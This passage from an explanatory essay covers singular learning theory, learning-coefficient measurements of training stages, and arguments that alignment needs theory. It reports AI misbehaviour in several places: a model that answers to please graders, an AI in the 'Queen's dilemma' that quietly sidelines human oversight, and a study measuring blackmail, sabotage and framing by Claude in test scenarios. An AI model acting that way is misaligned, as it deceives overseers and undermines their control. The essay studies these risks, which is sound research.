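I would still not rely too much on the count. A network changes in many ways during training, so people who already know the boundaries have a good chance of finding something that changes between them. The boundaries are also less clean than they look in the table. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together in the second stage, before this had any measurable effect on attention patterns or outputs.

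The study doesn't show that changes in degeneracy cause the structure to form, and Hoogland and colleagues leave that question to future work. The word "drives" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, lists the journal version with "and" instead.

Another problem is that nobody has a full theory of why the LLC sometimes falls. In the standard picture, the posterior shifts to more complex but more accurate solutions, so the LLC should rise. But it fell during the language model's third stage and during two of the regression model's stages. These falls don't contradict the free energy formula, because a lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy.

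These stages may not be phase transitions. A commenter on Timaeus's founding announcement doubted that anyone had shown a true phase transition in a non-toy network, arguing that an S-shaped loss curve isn't enough evidence. The transformer study is more cautious than the 2023 proposal. It describes the link to Bayesian phase transitions as an analogy that informs the method, and predicts that changes in larger models will be more gradual.

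The proposal listed ways it could fail. Most structure might form gradually, or transitions might be so frequent that nobody could sort them. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might not combine into an account of the whole network. Timaeus thinks the strongest criticism is that nobody yet knows how common phase transitions are, or whether they are a good target for alignment work.

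Murfet said in 2024 that early results on GPT-2 Small looked broadly similar to those on the three-million-parameter model, which is about fifty times smaller. He was uncertain about very large models. They learn many things at once, so one part of the network can go through a transition while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents, and the overall curve stays smooth. If that is right, researchers need to look at parts of the network separately.

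### Attention heads and susceptibilities

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC of individual attention heads through training in the same kind of two-layer language model. They estimated each head's LLC with every weight outside that head frozen. The heads' curves looked alike early in training and later separated according to what each head did. By the end, induction heads and heads that match brackets had low values, while heads that memorise common phrases had high ones. This makes sense if a low LLC means a simple job, since copying a repeated phrase takes one rule and memorising phrases means storing many separate facts.

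It is also the closest match so far to the biological analogy, in which similar cells turn into different tissues. But the researchers still had to use other methods to find out what each head did.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, tried to get the grouping from the measurements themselves. They ask how a head would respond if the training data shifted slightly, say towards computer code. They call this response the susceptibility, after the physicist's term for how a material responds to an outside field:

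χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The covariance is over many small perturbations of the trained network. φ is the rise in overall loss when only that head's weights move, and ΔL is the difference in loss between the shifted data and the original data. One can therefore estimate the response without retraining the network.

The same calculation works for a single token in its context. Roughly, a negative value means that changes to the head that hurt the network overall also make that token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely.

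Baker and colleagues computed these values for 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets and used principal component analysis on each layer separately to find the main patterns. The largest pattern accounts for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. In this pattern, all the heads respond similarly, and the tokens divide by where words begin and end. The next pattern separates the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four networks they trained.

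The agreement across four networks is unlikely to be luck. But this pattern accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the researchers knew from earlier work which heads to look for. Finding a circuit nobody knew about and then confirming it by other methods would be a harder test. The results also depend on SGLD, and Baker and colleagues say that how its settings affect their estimates remains poorly understood.

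More recent papers track susceptibilities through training and measure them for finer patterns in the data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) revisits the five stages of the small language model, and its summary still gives no main change for the fifth. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) breaks the data into patterns, each pairing a type of context with a type of continuation, and groups token sequences by how the model responds to them. It predicts that a network will show almost no response to a pattern until the network has developed structure sensitive to that pattern. This prediction is more specific than predicting a bend in one overall curve, and so easier to prove wrong.

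### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Some people took a bigger claim from the early introductions to SLT, that it explains why neural networks generalise, or predict well on new data. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) argues that SLT does not explain this.

Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials in a deliberately redundant way. The coefficient of x⁴, for instance, is a product of five parameters. Given the single data point (1, 1), both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit perfectly, and the constant is the more sensible guess. Skalse argues that the redundancy gives x⁴ a lower learning coefficient, so the model will tend to choose it instead. All of SLT's assumptions hold here, so they can't by themselves explain why a model generalises.

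Skalse also thinks that results about unlimited data don't address the real puzzle, which is how networks do so well with relatively little data. Classical theory already covers the unlimited case. He thinks networks do well because far more settings of their weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and SGD picks roughly at random among the settings that fit the data. He therefore isn't troubled by the difference between SGD and the posterior, which he considers small in practice.

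Murfet wasn't sure that the original version of the example worked as described, but he agreed that such models exist. He answered that a low learning coefficient means simple for a particular model, not simple in the ordinary sense.

Murfet then split the puzzle into two questions. The first is how a model with a huge number of parameters can generalise at all, and he thinks SLT comes close to answering it, apart from the gaps about SGD and finite data. The second is why neural networks in particular do generalise on real data, which he said existing results are far from resolving. The theory reduces this second question to explaining why networks reach a low loss with a low learning coefficient, and why a second quantity, the singular fluctuation, is also low.

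Skalse said that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet accepted that some introductory posts had let readers believe SLT had settled the second question. He wrote that, at least for now, he saw the theory's value in "understanding phase transitions and emergent structure", and Skalse agreed that it would probably be useful there.

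## The argument that alignment needs this science

If SLT is mainly useful for explaining how structure forms in a network, it helps with alignment only if alignment depends on that structure. In *You Are What You Eat*, which lists Murfet last of eight authors, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment does depend on it. They leave aside whose wishes an AI system should follow.

### From training data to behaviour

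The argument starts from how companies align models today. They fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, train it towards the answers people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), or have it judge its own answers against written principles (Constitutional AI). These methods all change the data a model learns from and do not directly set its internal workings. The data determine the loss, training on that loss builds internal structure, and that structure determines what the model does in situations that were not in its training data. Developers choose the data but understand little about how it leads to the model's behaviour.

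The data also don't determine the structure. Many settings of a network's weights reach the same low loss, and some of them solve the problem in different ways. For example, one model might learn to answer truthfully and another to give whatever answer its graders will accept. The two get the same scores as long as the graders can check every answer, but they may behave very differently once nobody can check. This is why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think testing alone can't provide assurance about widely deployed general systems.

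Watanabe (2024) raises a related problem in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research*. He notes that each parameter of a classical model usually has one definite role, so an inspector can read the parameters to see why the machine gave an answer. In a singular model the roles aren't unique, and "we cannot examine whether the model's learning is subject to the designer's intention". Treating all equivalent parameters as one doesn't help, because near a singularity the resulting space generally has infinitely many dimensions. He adds that nobody can state sensible prior beliefs about parameters with no fixed meaning, and that jumps in the posterior make it hard to tell whether learning has gone wrong. He would still keep singularities, because they also improve generalisation.

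Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues quote this remark to support their premise, but it is about a different problem. Watanabe's equivalent parameters make the network hard to inspect, but they can't behave differently after deployment because they give the same output for every input. The danger in the position paper comes from parameters that agree on the training data but differ on other inputs.

### Simple solutions that are slightly wrong

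Better data alone may not solve the problem. Even if the data specify aligned behaviour perfectly, so that the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, a simpler solution with a slightly higher loss can still hold most of the posterior probability until there are enough data. This follows from the free energy formula. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine training a model on a constitution and thousands of pages of detailed rules. A rule of thumb that works on most inputs may take far fewer effective parameters than a solution that represents every edge case and moral distinction.

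The less often such a shortcut fails, the more data it takes before the shortcut no longer has the lower free energy. Suppose, with invented figures, that its learning coefficient is lower by 100 and each failure adds 1 to the loss on that input. Ignoring the smaller terms, a shortcut that fails on one input in a thousand has the lower free energy up to about 1.4 million samples, and one that fails on one in a million has it up to about 2 billion. More data would therefore remove rare failures last, even though a rare failure can still be a disaster.

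Murfet had met this problem before, in work on making computers find programs from examples. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, describe "siren minima", which are wrong programs simple enough to draw the search away from the right one. A program can do this only if its excess loss is below λ log n / n, where λ is the learning coefficient of the correct solution. They suggest redesigning the programming language to make λ smaller, so that fewer wrong programs fall below this bound.

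There is little evidence that neural networks fall into the trap. The formula describes the Bayesian posterior, and its link to gradient descent remains unproven. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others on small transformers that learn regression from examples in the prompt. Training first approached a solution with a low estimated learning coefficient, then moved to a more complex one, as the theory would suggest. But the simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training tasks. The experiment supports the claim that training approaches simpler solutions first. The claim that the simple solution will be misaligned is a separate assumption based on the complexity of human values, and nobody making this argument has measured the learning coefficient of an aligned or a misaligned solution.

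### What counts as simple

Some alignment researchers, including Evan Hubinger, have assumed as a rough guide that training favors short programs, and have drawn worrying conclusions from this. Murfet replied in a 2024 post, *Simple versus Short*, that the worries may be justified, but that description length is the wrong measure of simplicity even for Bayesian learning, where the theory is much better established.

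The two measures agree when the loss near a solution is a sum of squares, because each parameter in use then adds 1/2 to λ. In more degenerate models, a parameter can add less. Murfet's example uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads the code of a program from a tape and runs it. He gives each symbol of the code a small probability ε of being misread each time the machine reads it. This turns the separate programs into points in a continuous space, with a loss surface around each one.

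Suppose a program still gives the right output when the machine misreads a particular symbol up to k times in a run. The cost of that symbol then follows in three steps:

1. A wrong output needs at least k + 1 misreadings, so its probability is proportional to at most ε^(k+1).
2. The loss in this setting grows as the square of that probability, so as ε^(2(k+1)).
3. The loss stays below a small tolerance δ as long as ε is below about δ^(1/(2(k+1))). By the volume definition of λ, the symbol adds at most 1/(2(k+1)).

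An unprotected symbol can therefore contribute 1/2, one that tolerates a single misreading at most 1/4, and one that tolerates two at most 1/6. If two programs are equally long and equally accurate, the one that tolerates errors better has the higher posterior probability. Murfet told AXRP that short instructions are no good if they are too fragile to carry out reliably.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, develop this into a general correspondence between programs and geometry. They count the patterns of misreadings that change a program's output, and show that these counts determine the shape of the loss surface around the program. For instance, if a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate code, an error in one piece of code never affects inputs handled by the other, so the entries in the loss's matrix of second derivatives that pair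 the two pieces are zero.

The worked example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. Its code allows 30 kinds of misreading. When the machine runs for two steps on six short inputs, a single misreading of any of 24 kinds never changes the answer. The other six kinds affect it, but some of their effects can offset one another, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions. One of the four corresponds to the rule that keeps the machine accepting after it has read an A, which is an essential part of the program.

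Murfet and Troiani call the resulting view structural Bayesianism. Bayesian learning can favour one algorithm over another even when both compute the same function, because changes to their parts have different effects. This would support the idea that internal structure matters to what a model learns. Their worked example is weaker support than it might seem, because it compares two machines that do the same task along only one direction of error, where their geometry is the same.

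In the September 2026 revision, the error-correction result covers only errors from a chosen set, so it doesn't bound λ when every kind of error can occur. No later step can correct an error in the final step, which writes the answer. If the set contains d errors and the program can correct any C of them together, λ for the restricted model is at most d/(2(C + 1)). For the 24 harmless misreadings, this gives 6, compared with 12 from the general bound. Running a program several times and taking a majority vote, which the 2024 post offered as an easy form of error correction, may also fail if errors can affect the voting.

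Nobody knows whether neural network training similarly favours robustness. Murfet's best candidate for an example is the "backup" attention head, which takes over when another head fails. He also wonders whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning might come to control its surroundings so that its own mistakes matter less. That would connect a statistical preference for robustness with a behaviour that alignment researchers fear, but he says this is speculation. Description length may still be useful too, since he contributed to an October 2025 paper that connects it with SLT.

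### Deep and shallow patterns

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, has argued that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Murfet told the podcast AXRP that this seems to him to be the core technical problem, and restated it in terms of data. Some patterns explain many observations. Arithmetic, Soares's example, applies wherever there is something to count. If networks take their structure from the data, they may build in such patterns more deeply than patterns that explain little.

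Reasoning and planning could be deep in this sense. The behaviour that developers add with RLHF may be much shallower. When the model later meets very different data, the shallow structure may fail first, which would leave a system that is still competent but no longer does what its developers wanted. Critics often attack the comparison with human evolution in Soares's post, and Murfet thinks they miss this more general point.

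Some evidence supports parts of the story. Deep linear networks and small transformers tend to learn the strongest or most common patterns in their data first. Other researchers have found that a little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. Their result shows that the added behaviour is fragile, but confirming Soares's claim would also require showing that capabilities survive the same training better. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how the two compare.

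Some deep patterns may be dangerous in themselves. Acquiring resources helps with almost any goal, so a model might learn to do it from many parts of its data. Murfet's example is the "Queen's dilemma", in which a very capable AI learns that human decisions are usually worse than its own. It sidelines people without ever openly contradicting them, so human oversight continues only as a formality.

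Murfet treats the claim that deeper patterns produce deeper structure as a question for theory to settle. He calls his account of how SLT would help a "motivating story" without much support yet. In this account, developmental interpretability would show which patterns in the data produced which structures, and researchers would then measure how well each structure would survive a change in the data. That measurement needs new geometric quantities beyond the learning coefficient. He thought the theory could eventually supply them, but in 2024 he still found it hard to say exactly how this would help with alignment.

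### Is such understanding necessary, or even possible?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of the steam engine to answer one objection, that alignment can do without theory, as capabilities research mostly has. Engineers built the early engines by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, accidents killed people, governments investigated, and safety came to require thermodynamics. Advanced AI could likewise push the world into conditions far from anything in its training data. This is a good reason to want a theory, but much weaker evidence that the theory will be SLT, or that it will arrive before the accidents, since for steam it did not.

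The other view is that the understanding they want is out of reach, so effort should go into safeguards on deployed systems and into policy. They answer that sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into more readable components, have already found rich structure in large language models. They also suggest that larger models may be easier to interpret, and they quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington on learning what is inside a star, a task that once looked hopeless. They concede that safety may need more understanding than anyone can get.

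That concession looks more important now than it did in early 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, then announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to fully understand how networks work, and now favours research that can help safety within about 18 months.

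Difficulty is only one reason for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic soon needs ways to monitor their internal activity. It also has real incidents of misbehaviour to explain. Both teams had also been studying finished networks rather than how networks develop. Still, the change makes it harder to cite progress in interpretability as a sign that deep understanding is coming.

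### Is alignment through data really shallow?

Anthropic has also published a fairly direct test of this premise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios that tempted it to do so.

| Training data | Misaligned actions |
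|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice data look much less like the test, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to talk about it. They also contain only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the row above. The model trained on them did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train directly on scenarios like the test, because this could lower the score without a matching improvement elsewhere and so hide the problem. In other experiments they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, together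 with stories about admirable AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The strong form of the premise is wrong, because all these methods work by shaping data and some of them changed behaviour in situations quite unlike the training examples. A weaker form still holds, because good behaviour learned from examples alone was often shallow. Kutasov and colleagues think that where safety training has gaps, a model reverts to what it learned in pretraining. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which fits that explanation and resembles Murfet's picture of deep and shallow patterns. Seven months later, Lindsey still wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

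Someone who thinks experiments are enough can point out that Kutasov and colleagues got these results by trying many datasets, with no theory of how data shape structure. Murfet's side can answer that the results surprised the researchers, and that nobody could have predicted which dataset would work. Neither publication tests SLT. A test would require researchers to use the theory's measurements to predict, before running the audits, which training will carry over to new situations.

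### Could the theory make AI more dangerous?

A theory that explained how data shape a network's abilities could also help people build more capable networks. When Filan raises this on AXRP, Murfet says he has discussed it at length with colleagues and is still very uncertain. Theory is hard to judge in advance because one result can suddenly open up many others, and he admits that his answer could look foolish within six months. His group tries to favour directions that seem to help alignment more than capabilities.

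Murfet argues that if companies can build dangerous systems by scaling up current ones and making sensible engineering choices, a little more theory adds little danger. He thinks the record so far suggests they can, since capabilities have needed "essentially no theory". He suspects that alignment is a different kind of problem and may be stuck without theory. He would find it "extremely embarrassing" if humanity faced catastrophe and then learned that a fairly small number of people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it.

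The danger is greater if capabilities stall and only a better theory can restart progress, because SLT might then supply the missing insight. Murfet says that if progress does stall, and theory looks likely to be critical to restarting it, he and his colleagues would have to reconsider the trade-off. The case for continuing would be weaker still if experimental work at the big companies were also solving the core problems of alignment without theory.
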